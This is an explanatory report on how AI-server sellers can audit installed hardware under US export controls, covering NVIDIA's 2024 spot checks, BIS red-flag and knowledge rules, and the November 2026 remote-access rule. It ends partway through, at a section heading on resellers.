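# Auditing installed AI servers: how sellers can check where the hardware is and who uses it

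## How AI servers reach their users, and NVIDIA's request for audits

An audit of installed AI servers checks, after a sale, whether the buyer still has the machines, where they are, who runs them and who uses them. Sellers do this because the United States forbids anyone to supply the most advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes these controls into the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and enforces them. The EAR still apply to goods once they are abroad, so a legally exported server can be involved in a violation two or three sales later.

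Audits of installed AI servers came to public notice in December 2024, when the news site The Information reported that NVIDIA, the American company that designs most AI chips, had asked two companies that build servers around its chips to check on customers in Southeast Asia. What those companies could learn depends on what an AI server is and how many companies handle it before it reaches its user.

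### Chips, servers and racks

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. NVIDIA's H100, launched in 2022, is the usual example. Data centres rarely handle these chips singly. Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte build AI servers by mounting several chips, commonly eight, in one metal chassis with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and cooling. The servers sit in racks, which are steel cabinets about two metres tall. In NVIDIA's largest systems, the whole rack is one product whose 72 chips work as a single machine.

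Each server has a serial number. The maker prints it on a label on the chassis and stores it in the machine's electronics, where software can read it. Each chip inside has its own serial number, so an eight-chip server has at least nine. The simplest audit is to compare the numbers in the seller's records with the numbers on the machines.

BIS decides which chips count as advanced mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers:

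2 × 495 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The strictest control begins at a total processing performance of 4,800. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS rewrote its entry for AI chips and also marked, in nine entries of its control list, the products that reach the same performance. A server containing H100s is therefore controlled, just as the chip itself is.

### From NVIDIA to the renter

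Take one eight-chip server on its way to a data centre in Malaysia.

NVIDIA sells the chips to a server maker. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, NVIDIA classed server makers as direct customers, along with distributors and system integrators (companies that assemble and install whole systems). The cloud companies, other businesses and public bodies that buy from them are indirect customers. NVIDIA knows how many chips the server maker bought, but much less about what happens to them next. It was estimating even which part of the world the machines were for. In its *Segment Information* note for the following year, NVIDIA estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Some very large buyers are an exception, since NVIDIA now also counts cloud providers and AI model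 developers among its direct customers.

A server maker often sells straight to the company that will install the server, but it may instead sell to a distributor, a wholesaler that buys from manufacturers in bulk. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names only three major distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). These rarely deal with end customers. They work through a great many resellers, mostly small and spread around the world. After selling to a distributor, the server maker has a record of the serial number, the distributor's name and a delivery address. It may also have an end-user statement naming the company meant to install the server, but that name came from somebody further down the chain.

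An honest reseller is probably the best informed party about the end customer, because it knows who paid and where the servers were shipped. But if the reseller lies, the companies above it in the supply chain have a false name on file. Singapore's law minister, K Shanmugam, described such a case in March 2025. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reported that the authorities had accused several people of misleading the suppliers of Dell and Supermicro servers about who would actually use the servers.

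The end customer owns the servers but often rents a hall for them in a data centre, where the landlord provides floor space, power, cooling and guards. The landlord knows who its tenant is and how much electricity the tenant uses, but has no particular reason to know who sold the servers or whether the tenant owns them. Another company, the operator, may run the servers day to day.

The last party is the renter, which uses the server's computing power over a network and may be in another country. The end customer knows the name on the account and who pays the bill, but it can less easily see whether the account holder passes the computing power on to someone else. The renter can use the server without ever learning its serial number.

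According to trade records described in IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*, the California server maker Aivres Systems shipped at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, the NVIDIA generation after the H100's. Aivres is an indirect subsidiary of a Chinese company, IEIT Systems. The recipients included the cloud companies Aolani and Megaspeed, which provide AI computing to the Chinese groups ByteDance and Alibaba. Chinese companies may therefore both own the seller and use the servers while the hardware stays in Southeast Asia. The records do not establish that anybody sent a restricted chip to China illegally.

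### Export, reexport, transfer and diversion

US law has a separate term for each kind of move. An export takes the server out of the United States. A reexport moves it from one foreign country to another, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Get Ready Here They Come*, a note on the definitions that took effect in 2016. An in-country transfer gives it a new user or a new use within the same foreign country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Transfer (in-country)* (2016).

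Flying a server from California to a distributor in Singapore is an export. Trucking it on to Malaysia is a reexport. If the Malaysian buyer then sells it to the tenant of the next data center cage, the sale is an in-country transfer, even if the server has not moved.

A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for one of these moves. Anyone applying for a licence to ship AI chips or servers must attach a purchase order and state the total TPP of the goods (about 127,000 for one eight-chip H100 server). BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order, so the government has a record of the quantity approved for each licensed sale. In 2024, however, sellers had to know who owned the buyer, because a sale to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia generally needed no licence, while a sale to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary did.

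Diversion means moving controlled goods to a place, user or use that US rules forbid without a licence. Renting out computing power does not move goods and mostly fell outside the controls for years, until a BIS rule of November 2026 extended licensing to large-scale rental by Chinese companies.

### What an audit can ask

An auditor can ask whether the buyer still has the server, where it is, who runs it, and who uses it. A reassuring answer to one of these questions does not rule out a bad answer to another.

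If the auditor finds the right serial number on a working machine in the Malaysian hall, and the label is genuine, the inspection establishes who has the server and where it is that day. It does not show whether the people using the server work for the buyer, and it gives no information about renters. If the server is missing from the hall, the auditor has reason to investigate but no proof of diversion, because the server may have gone to the buyer's other site or to a lawful new owner.

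The question in Shanmugam's case was where the servers were. They had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and the authorities did not know whether they had stayed there. By then, there was also the question of who was using such servers. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese AI engineers were working with brokers to use NVIDIA-equipped servers outside China, without needing to bring banned chips into the country. An inspector counting those servers would have found them all in place but would not have learned who was using them.

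Avellar and Grunewald divide the checks a little differently, into location, user and use. Their "user" covers both the company that acquires the hardware and the one that gets access to it. "Use" means the purpose of the computing. Identifying the user isn't enough to check this, since a renter that gives its real name may still be doing something that US rules prohibit.

### The request of December 2024

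The Information reported on 19 December 2024 that the Commerce Department had recently asked NVIDIA to look into how its products had reached China over the past year, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard, *US' commerce dept asks Nvidia to probe how chips ended up in China*. NVIDIA then asked Supermicro and Dell to make spot checks on customers in Southeast Asia. According to Quartz's *Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell how its advanced AI chips ended up*, the checks were meant to verify that those customers still had the servers they had bought, which is only the first of the four possible questions.

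It made sense for NVIDIA to ask the server makers to do the audits, because they sold to the customers and had the serial numbers. This also meant that each server maker would be checking its own buyers.

All three companies answered reporters, but none confirmed or denied the spot checks in their published statements. NVIDIA insisted that customers and partners adhere to the export restrictions, and added that grey-market resale (resale outside the maker's approved channels) "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". Dell pointed to its rules for distributors and resellers and said it would go as far as ending its relationship with a partner that broke them. Supermicro said it follows the US requirements and investigates if it learns that a third party has exported without a licence. Neither Dell nor Supermicro described going back to inspect installed machines. The Commerce Department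 did not respond to Reuters.

The whole account rests on unnamed sources. A person close to the Commerce Department described the purpose of the spot checks, and a person close to Supermicro described the tricks customers used against them. The outlets that repeated the story, including Bloomberg in March 2025, credited The Information and added no confirmation of their own. Reuters wrote of "spot checks" and Bloomberg used "audit", which could differ greatly, since a spot check covers a sample and an audit might try to account for everything. Nobody has published NVIDIA's instructions or the number of customers or servers involved.

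Five people involved in smuggling NVIDIA chips told The Information that they had so far got past Supermicro's inspections. Their claim deserves some caution because smugglers have reasons to boast and no outsider could check it. Smugglers whom Supermicro had caught would also have been less likely to appear in the story. Nobody knows how many customers Supermicro inspected, so the five accounts can't show how often its inspections fail.

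The described method is more believable than the tally. The person close to Supermicro said that some customers had copied the serial numbers of servers bought from the company and attached them to other servers they had access to. Some smugglers also altered the serial numbers in the servers' operating systems, which would mislead an inspector who checked there instead of reading the label. In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged something similar when they charged three people linked to Supermicro over a scheme that involved dummy servers with real-looking labels. If the 2024 account is right, people around Supermicro already knew then that a matching serial number was weak evidence that a customer still had the server.

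Neither NVIDIA nor the two server makers appear to have published any results. Investing.com's *U.S. pressures Nvidia, SMCI to probe AI chip smuggling to China* (2024) reported that the inspections were continuing, and little about them seems to have been made public since. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and remarked that a Blackwell rack system weighs nearly two tons and will not fit in a backpack. He did not mention the inspections in that remark. The weight is a poor argument against diversion, because a system shipped to Malaysia as freight can be shipped out the same way.

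In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in March, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren wrote that reporting available at the time had already contradicted Huang. They asked the Commerce Department to verify end users independently and in person before it reauthorised any licences for China or for intermediaries in Southeast Asia. The closest thing to a stated result concerned a single customer, Megaspeed, which was then under US and Singaporean investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Huang said in November 2026 that NVIDIA had "counted every one" of the chips there.

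### Why Southeast Asia

The Information described the region as a hot spot for smuggling to China, but there are also legitimate reasons for large numbers of AI servers to be there. Billions of dollars have gone into data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, much of the demand comes from Chinese technology companies, and international companies route their purchases through Singapore. The senators' letter mentions that Malaysian imports of AI chips rose by more than 3,000% within one year, which either data-centre construction or smuggling could explain.

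Governments in the region were also not checking for Washington. Tan See Leng, a Singaporean minister, told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account and its customs service helps foreign investigators where Singaporean law permits (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls*, 2025). Malaysia did not require permits for sending advanced US chips on to other countries until July 2025. This may be part of why the Commerce Department turned to the sellers.

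NVIDIA's sales through Singapore alarmed many people, but they are easy to misread. In the year to January 2025, NVIDIA billed $23.7 billion to customers in Singapore, or 18% of its revenue, up from $2.3 billion two years earlier. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue, so at least $21 billion of goods invoiced there went somewhere else. NVIDIA said that customers centralise their invoicing in Singapore. Tan See Leng, Singapore's Second Minister for Trade and Industry, gave the same explanation for the third quarter of 2024, when the share billed to Singapore reached 22%, and put physical deliveries that quarter at under 1% of NVIDIA's revenue (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*, 2025).

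In late 2025 NVIDIA stopped reporting revenue by billing address and began to report it by the location of the customer's headquarters. It recalculated the earlier years, so the same $130.5 billion exists in two versions:

| Year to January 2025, $ billion | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | not listed |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
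| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |

Customers with headquarters in Singapore must now fall under "Other", which totals only $4.4 billion, so at least $19 billion of the Singapore billing belonged to companies based elsewhere. The change added $16.2 billion to the American row and $7.9 billion to the Chinese row. These are net figures that combine shifts among all the rows, so they don't show how much of the Singapore billing belonged to Chinese companies.

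Even the $7.9 billion does not measure diversion. NVIDIA could lawfully sell some products to Chinese companies, including weaker AI chips it designed for that market, and the totals also include gaming cards. The figures also provide little information about NVIDIA's indirect customers, whom the spot checks targeted. If NVIDIA sold eight chips to Supermicro and the finished server went to a front company in Malaysia and then to Shenzhen, those chips would appear in the right-hand column as American revenue, because Supermicro is an American company.

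In November 2026 the Financial Times, in a story that CNA ran as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, reported that NVIDIA had booked $104 billion through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72% in a year. This figure can't be compared with the $23.7 billion to measure growth, because it counts the subsidiary's sales, which include some revenue from Taiwan and China. The same story reported that NVIDIA had told its server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with the new US rule.

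Individual cases are much smaller, but they are better evidence that the region was worth checking. The research group C4ADS traced $13.4 million of NVIDIA chips along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that prosecutors in Singapore have charged a director over the purchase of 917 servers from a local company, Aperia International. They allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal activity by the seller. The 41 transactions ran from May 2024 to February 2025, two months after the news of the spot checks.

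## What US export law expects a seller to know

A server maker is responsible for its own sales and, to a much smaller extent, for what its customers do afterwards. How far it is responsible depends largely on what it knew when it shipped the server. Some licence requirements apply regardless of what the seller knew. If a server needs a licence to enter a country, shipping it without one is a violation even if the seller made an honest mistake. But several controls on AI servers apply only if the seller knows something about the buyer or the intended use.

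Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any restricted-country company, meaning one whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The requirement dates from November 2023. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS reminded exporters of it on 31 May 2026. A seller that ships to a Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence may say it did not know who the parent was, and the case then depends on what counts as knowing.

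### Knowledge and red flags

Under the EAR, a person knows a fact if they are certain of it or aware of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A sales manager who never saw a Chinese buyer's name may still have known about the buyer in the legal sense.

BIS explains how to apply the definition in its "Know Your Customer" guidance (Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the EAR). The seller checks the information it receives in the ordinary course of business for red flags, which are signs of possible diversion. If it finds none, it may rely on the customer's statements and has no general duty to "go behind" them, although a particular rule can create one. If it finds a red flag, it has to ask about the end use, the end user and the final country, then reassess the whole transaction in light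 of the answers. A seller that still has doubts should give up the sale or submit the facts to BIS in a licence application.

Many of the listed red flags are older than the AI controls and apply equally to other goods, such as machine tools. The buyer may be reluctant to discuss what the product is for, offer cash for something that companies normally finance, or give a freight company's address as the final destination. A customer declining routine installation, training or maintenance matters more for auditing. AI servers are heavy, need special power and cooling, and often come with a support contract, so a buyer that wants no engineer on site is giving up valuable help. The seller also loses its most natural chance to see where the machines are.

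The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps adding to its list of red flags. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs counted eight new ones in the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). Sellers also have to compare names with the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025), a collection of official notices, records that BIS added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on 23 November 2026. Another rule would extend the controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027. For now, a seller may therefore search the list for a listed company's subsidiary and find nothing.

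The guidance also warns sellers not to "self-blind". A company may not, for example, tell its sales staff to stop customers from saying where the goods will go. A policy of avoiding bad news does not protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor in a penalty case.

It is less clear what this means for a server maker that never audits. The warning concerns information that would reach the company without an audit. On that reading, a maker with no red flags on file does nothing wrong by not auditing. A maker that cancelled a planned visit after a tip about the customer would be in a much worse position, because the tip is a red flag and the cancellation looks like avoidance.

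### The guidance of May 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS announced on 12 May that it would rescind the rule, and the next day it published guidance for the industry. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind And Replace* (2025) interpreted the change as an attempt to push companies into stricter voluntary checks by threatening more enforcement.

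The guidance added red flags specific to AI chips. BIS told sellers to be wary of buyers that had never received such chips before October 2022, when the United States first restricted them, and of buyers with little or no online presence. Other warning signs were an unknown installation address, a headquarters or parent company the seller could not trace, and a data centre that could not show it was able to run the equipment.

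Some of these signs are more reliable than others. An unknown installation address is hard to explain innocently, because someone has to arrange power and cooling before an AI server can run. The October 2022 test flags front companies founded to evade the controls, but it must also flag many legitimate cloud companies that entered the business during the AI boom.

BIS also recommended steps to take before a sale, which the law firm Miller & Chevalier summarised. The seller should:

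- check the customer's date of incorporation, address and intended use
- tell the customer that the chips would need a licence for certain destinations
- ask for an end-user certificate with detailed information
- get a written statement from the data centre and, if possible, verify it independently
- judge whether the data centre is capable of operating the equipment

The words "if possible" come closest to suggesting a visit, but a seller could also verify the statement by asking the landlord or checking public records.

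A policy statement published the same day dealt with companies that rent computing power. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, supplying a data centre that would train AI models for companies based in China or other embargoed countries became a red flag for the seller. This was because the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which the EAR already prohibited, but BIS did not ban the rental itself.

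Guidance does not bind companies as a regulation does. But Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) warned that if a company had not updated its policies to match the guidance, BIS could hold that against it in a later enforcement case. A seller that ignored the new red flags would also find it harder to claim ignorance.

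### When a seller answers for a resale

Suppose a server maker shipped 50 servers to a Malaysian-owned company in January 2026, when the sale needed no licence, and the company sold them to a firm in Shenzhen in August. Sending the servers to China was a reexport by the Malaysian company, which needed a licence for it. If the server maker had no unresolved red flags on file in January, it is not liable for the resale.

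Suppose the Malaysian company was a month old, gave no installation address and turned down the installation service, and the sales manager shipped anyway. BIS could argue that the maker was aware of a high probability that the servers would go on to a forbidden buyer. The maker's violation would then be its own shipment in January, and the resale in August would help prove it.

A maker that learns of the resale only afterwards has not broken the law by its original sale. But once it knows, it is restricted by General Prohibition 10 of the EAR. As quoted by Arnold & Porter, the rule bars anyone who knows of a violation connected with an item from selling, financing, storing, using or servicing it, among other things. Crowell & Moring, writing about Chinese-made chips that BIS presumes to be illegal, described the missing licence as a taint that makes any later repair or financing a further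 violation. The maker therefore can no longer repair the 50 servers or supply parts for them without a licence. The resale is also a red flag for the Malaysian company's next order.

An audit can therefore give a seller new duties. If a maker counts a customer's servers and finds 20 missing, it must resolve the matter before dealing with that customer again. If it had never looked, it could have kept supplying the customer, provided no warning had reached it. This gives sellers a reason not to audit, which the rule against self-blinding only partly removes.

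### The data-centre control of November 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, sellers mainly had to ask who was buying the servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect from 19 November, added the question of whom the buyer would rent them to. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, the government's new term for AI.

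The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took this as a sign that the government had been split over whether to issue the rule.

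The main new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the servers are going to a data centre, anywhere outside the United States, that gives or will give restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the total for all the chips concerned). The law firm Sheppard calculates in *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) that 95 eight-chip H100 servers exceed 12 million, as do five of NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 racks. An H100 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 95 need about one megawatt. The May 2025 guidance had directed sellers' attention to data centres above ten megawatts.

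The threshold applies to the computing power the data centre provides, whatever the size of the shipment. A maker that sells a single server to a data centre already over the limit needs a licence for that server, even if other makers supplied all the other equipment. BIS also adds up capacity across "linked data centres" (separate sites that share work over a network), so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between two buildings.

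The control also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that it applies to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted-country company or provides models to it. If a Singaporean start-up rents the servers and trains a model on them for a client in Shanghai, the client's nationality matters to the seller of the servers. BIS makes an exception for data centres that provide these companies only with commercial recommender systems, such as software that ranks products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement. Otherwise BIS decides each licence application case by case, and no general licence exceptions apply.

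The control also applies to servers that are already installed. If an operator in Thailand installs servers for a Japanese client and a year later rents them to a Chinese one, BIS considers the change of use an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this holds whether or not the company that has the servers took part in the original sale. Whoever makes the change, such as the operator or the owner, needs the licence. A server maker that sold the machines in good faith has not made the change, but General Prohibition 10 would restrict its support work once it found out.

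### Notice and customer records

A company that ships servers without a licence must now warn the recipient that using them later for restricted rental will require BIS authorisation. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) places this duty in section 744.24(e). According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), the seller must also tell the recipient to follow the EAR's Know Your Customer guidance.

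Resellers have the same duty, so a server maker should warn its distributor, which should warn its reseller, and so on down to the data centre. One dishonest reseller can stop the warning from reaching the data centre. If the warning does arrive, the data centre will find it hard to claim later that it did not know the rule.

The second demand, for records, takes much more work to meet. BIS expects a seller to show that it lacks knowledge of a forbidden use by obtaining information about the data centre's own checks on its customers and being able to produce it. Those checks must cover whether restricted-country persons own or control any of the customers, directly or indirectly. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from using restructurings and spin-offs to escape the rule. Holland & Knight stress that control counts as well as ownership. A Cayman Islands company in which a Chinese group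 holds 30% of the shares but appoints most of the directors could therefore be a problem.

The new section reverses the starting point of the older guidance in Supplement No. 3, which lets a seller rely on the customer's statements unless it sees a red flag or an express requirement applies. The new section comes close to being an express requirement to check those statements. Many sellers will not have the information at hand. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that, under existing contracts for computing power, suppliers and operators may be unable to see who their customers' customers are. A server maker that sold through a distributor may have no contract with the data centre at all.

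### If the data centre will not answer

Law firms describe the consequence of a customer's refusal to answer differently. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) calls a refusal a red flag that the seller must resolve before proceeding, as does the summary in the National Law Review. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says sellers "are presumed to know" of a prohibited use, and Holland & Knight and WilmerHale read the rule the same way.

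The regulation's wording shows that each group is partly right. Sheppard's article in the National Law Review quotes Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1), under which a refusal "shall be considered a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The same sentence exempts a seller that can resolve the red flag before proceeding. A refusal is therefore a red flag at first, and it becomes presumed knowledge if the seller ships without resolving the red flag.

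With an ordinary red flag, such as an unexplained cash payment, BIS has to show that a seller who ignored it was aware of a high probability of diversion. If a seller ignores a refusal to answer under section 744.24, BIS can rely on a presumption instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had already applied a similar presumption to chip factories, which must treat certain advanced chips as controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise.

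Note 3 is stricter than the word "refusal" suggests. It covers a data centre that is unable to provide the information as well as one that declines, so an honest operator that never asked its customers about their shareholders causes the same difficulty as an evasive one. The seller also has to resolve the red flag before it ships. Even good evidence is too late for the exception if it arrives after shipment, although the word "presumptively" may leave the seller some room to defend itself.

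However, the quoted wording doesn't require the answer to come from the data centre. A seller could perhaps get it from company registers, the customers or an independent auditor. Sometimes arithmetic would be enough. A data centre with 40 H100 servers and no linked sites has a total capacity of about 5 million TPP, so it can't be giving anybody more than 12 million.

### Five countries and the exemption for American buyers

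Under the same rule, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Shipments already on their way on 19 November may go ahead under the earlier rules if they arrive within 30 days.

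This requirement depends on the product and the country, so a seller cannot defend an unlicensed shipment by showing that its customer was honest. A Malaysian company now also needs a licence to sell a server to another tenant in the same data centre, unless the exemption for American buyers applies. BIS will decide applications case by case, considering national security, how well the country's export controls work, and how far its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

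The exemption covers transactions in which the final recipient or end user has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States. An American distributor in the middle of the chain does not qualify the sale. The seller has to report each month under section 743.10, by the first business day of the following month. According to the summary in the National Law Review, the report names:

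- the parties and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its stock code and its export classification
- the TPP, the quantity and the date

That list does not include serial numbers. BIS will know that an American cloud company received 300 servers in Johor in December, but not which 300. To match a particular machine to a particular sale, an inspector will also need the supplier's own records.

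The exemption lifts only the requirement for the five countries. WilmerHale notes that section 744.24 has no exception for data centres run by American companies, so an American operator in Malaysia that rents too much capacity to Chinese companies still needs a licence. A company with its headquarters in California and its ultimate parent in China, structured much like the server maker Aivres, seems to fit the exemption's wording. But it is also a restricted-country company, so the older ownership control would still require a licence.

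### Services that were already running

Under section 744.24(b)(3), data centres that were giving restricted-country companies large amounts of computing power before the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days of its effective date if they want to continue, or "face future export restrictions". The rule takes effect on 19 November 2026, so the deadline is 17 February 2027.

The provision is hard to apply. BIS does not define "significant" computing power, though A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to assume the 12 million threshold applies. The rule requires the operator to obtain the licence within 90 days, which depends on how fast BIS works, although A&O Shearman describes the 90 days as a window for applying. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is also unclear which existing arrangements qualify.

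For a server maker, the deadline mostly affects the next sale. An operator that keeps serving a large Chinese customer after 17 February without a licence risks losing its supply of American chips, and any maker with an order from that operator would have a red flag to deal with. A careful maker would ask for the licence or for evidence that the service had ended.

### Whether anyone must inspect the servers

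Section 744.24 requires sellers to gather information, keep it and pass on a warning, and section 743.10 requires reports. The law firms' accounts of the rule mention no duty on a seller to visit a data centre or count the hardware in it. The Know Your Customer guidance requires inquiry when there is a red flag, but leaves the method to the seller. If a visit is the only convincing way to resolve a red flag, the seller has to inspect or give up the sale.

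BIS has relied on paperwork even for chips going to China. In January 2026 it moved applications to sell China the H200, a more capable relative of the H100, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under that rule, published in the Federal Register, the exporter certifies before delivery that the recipient has adequate security procedures and that an independent laboratory has tested the chips in the United States.

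Under the validated end-user programme, BIS approves a company in advance to receive certain goods without a separate licence each time. The regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile require such a company to let US government officials, not sellers, review its compliance on site. The November rule abolished the version of the programme designed for data centres but kept the general one. BIS can also attach conditions to an individual licence, including consent to inspection.

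### The dispute over BIS's authority

A server maker that checks on the renters of its servers is enforcing a control that BIS may not have had the power to impose. BIS's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology. A customer in Shanghai who rents a server in Malaysia receives none of these, only the results of a computation. BIS used to take that view. WilmerHale quotes its earlier advice that the service of providing computing capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the user.

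BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended the 2018 Act to remote access through cloud services, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the bill. BIS's support is fair but not conclusive evidence of this, because an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has.

The reply is that the rule licenses hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control a "logical extension of existing controls", because supplying the same chips to the same companies already required a licence. This seems a strong answer for new shipments. BIS has long made exports depend on what the buyer intends to do with the goods, and a seller that knows a Chinese company will use a server knows something about its intended use. The earlier advice on cloud services applied to the provider, which sends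 nothing abroad, not to the company that ships the server.

Installed servers are a harder case for BIS. The 2018 Act, like the EAR, counts a change of end use or end user as an in-country transfer, which supports BIS's authority. But it is unclear whether someone who rents a server's computing power is its end user or a customer of the company that operates it. If the operator remains the end user and its business was always renting out computing power, replacing a Japanese client with a Chinese one may change nothing that the Act covers. BIS's rule on later changes of use requires the Act to cover that replacement.

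BIS's position is weakest on services that were already running, where neither the user nor the use has changed. WilmerHale point out that BIS does not say which prohibition a licence would lift in these cases. BIS may be threatening "future export restrictions" to get round this difficulty, because it controls future shipments whether or not it controls the existing service.

Since 2023 the EAR have required a licence for chips "for an entity" based in a restricted country. In the explanation published with the rule, BIS maintains that this requirement has always covered chips in a third country if such an entity was the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that violated the requirement to disclose this voluntarily.

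The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, and the agency's own record supports the firm's view. In May 2025 BIS described training models for Chinese companies in foreign data centres as a red flag for military uses. It would hardly have needed that indirect argument if renting those companies most of a data centre had plainly been illegal since 2023. The phrase "for an entity" is broad enough to be read as BIS reads it, but few sellers are likely to have read it that way at the time.

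The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary procedure for challenging federal rules, so a court may not consider these questions until a company contests a penalty. Congress could settle most of them sooner by passing the bill. In the meantime the rule is in force, and a seller that ships without asking who rents the servers is relying on a court to eventually strike it down.

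## The right to inspect servers after they are sold

The EAR can oblige a seller to find out about its customer, but they give the seller no power to enter the customer's building. After a sale the buyer owns the server, and another company often owns the hall where it stands. A server maker's employee who walked in uninvited would be trespassing, even if the company had good reason to think the servers were about to leave for Shenzhen. (A company that leases servers out is better placed, because it remains the owner and the lease usually lets it inspect.)

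The seller therefore needs permission, which is easiest to get before the sale, while the buyer still wants something. It can come from several places:

| Source of the permission | Who can enforce it | Against whom | If a reseller left it out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audit clause in a direct sale | The server maker | The buyer that signed | Does not arise |
| Audit clause passed down through resellers | Each seller | Its own buyer | Everyone below that reseller is free of it |
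| Partner-programme terms | The company that runs the programme | Members of the programme | The reseller may lose its membership, but the end customer owes nothing |
| Warranty and support terms | The company giving the support | Whoever asks for support | Little changes, because the customer deals with the maker directly |
| Licence condition | BIS | The licence holder, and others told of the condition | BIS can hold the licence holder responsible |

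### Audit clauses

An audit clause is a buyer's promise in the sales contract to let the seller check the goods later. To be useful, it should name the sites and let the inspector read serial numbers. It should also set a short notice period, because a buyer with a month's warning has time to borrow servers and fill the empty racks. The buyer should have to arrange access with the landlord and ask the seller before moving or reselling the machines.

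The contract also needs to settle what happens if the buyer refuses an inspection. Otherwise the maker has to sue. A court might eventually order the buyer to open the hall, but the buyer could move the servers out in a day. Damages would also be hard to win, since the buyer has already paid for the servers and the maker would struggle to show that the refusal caused it a loss. Letting the maker cancel outstanding orders and stop support is more practical. That is a serious threat to a cloud company that wants the next generation of chips, but not to a front company that never meant to order again.

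Server makers rarely publish their contracts with large customers, so outsiders can't tell how common inspection clauses are. Neither Dell nor Supermicro claimed a contractual right to inspect in the statements that reporters quoted in December 2024.

### When the servers pass through resellers

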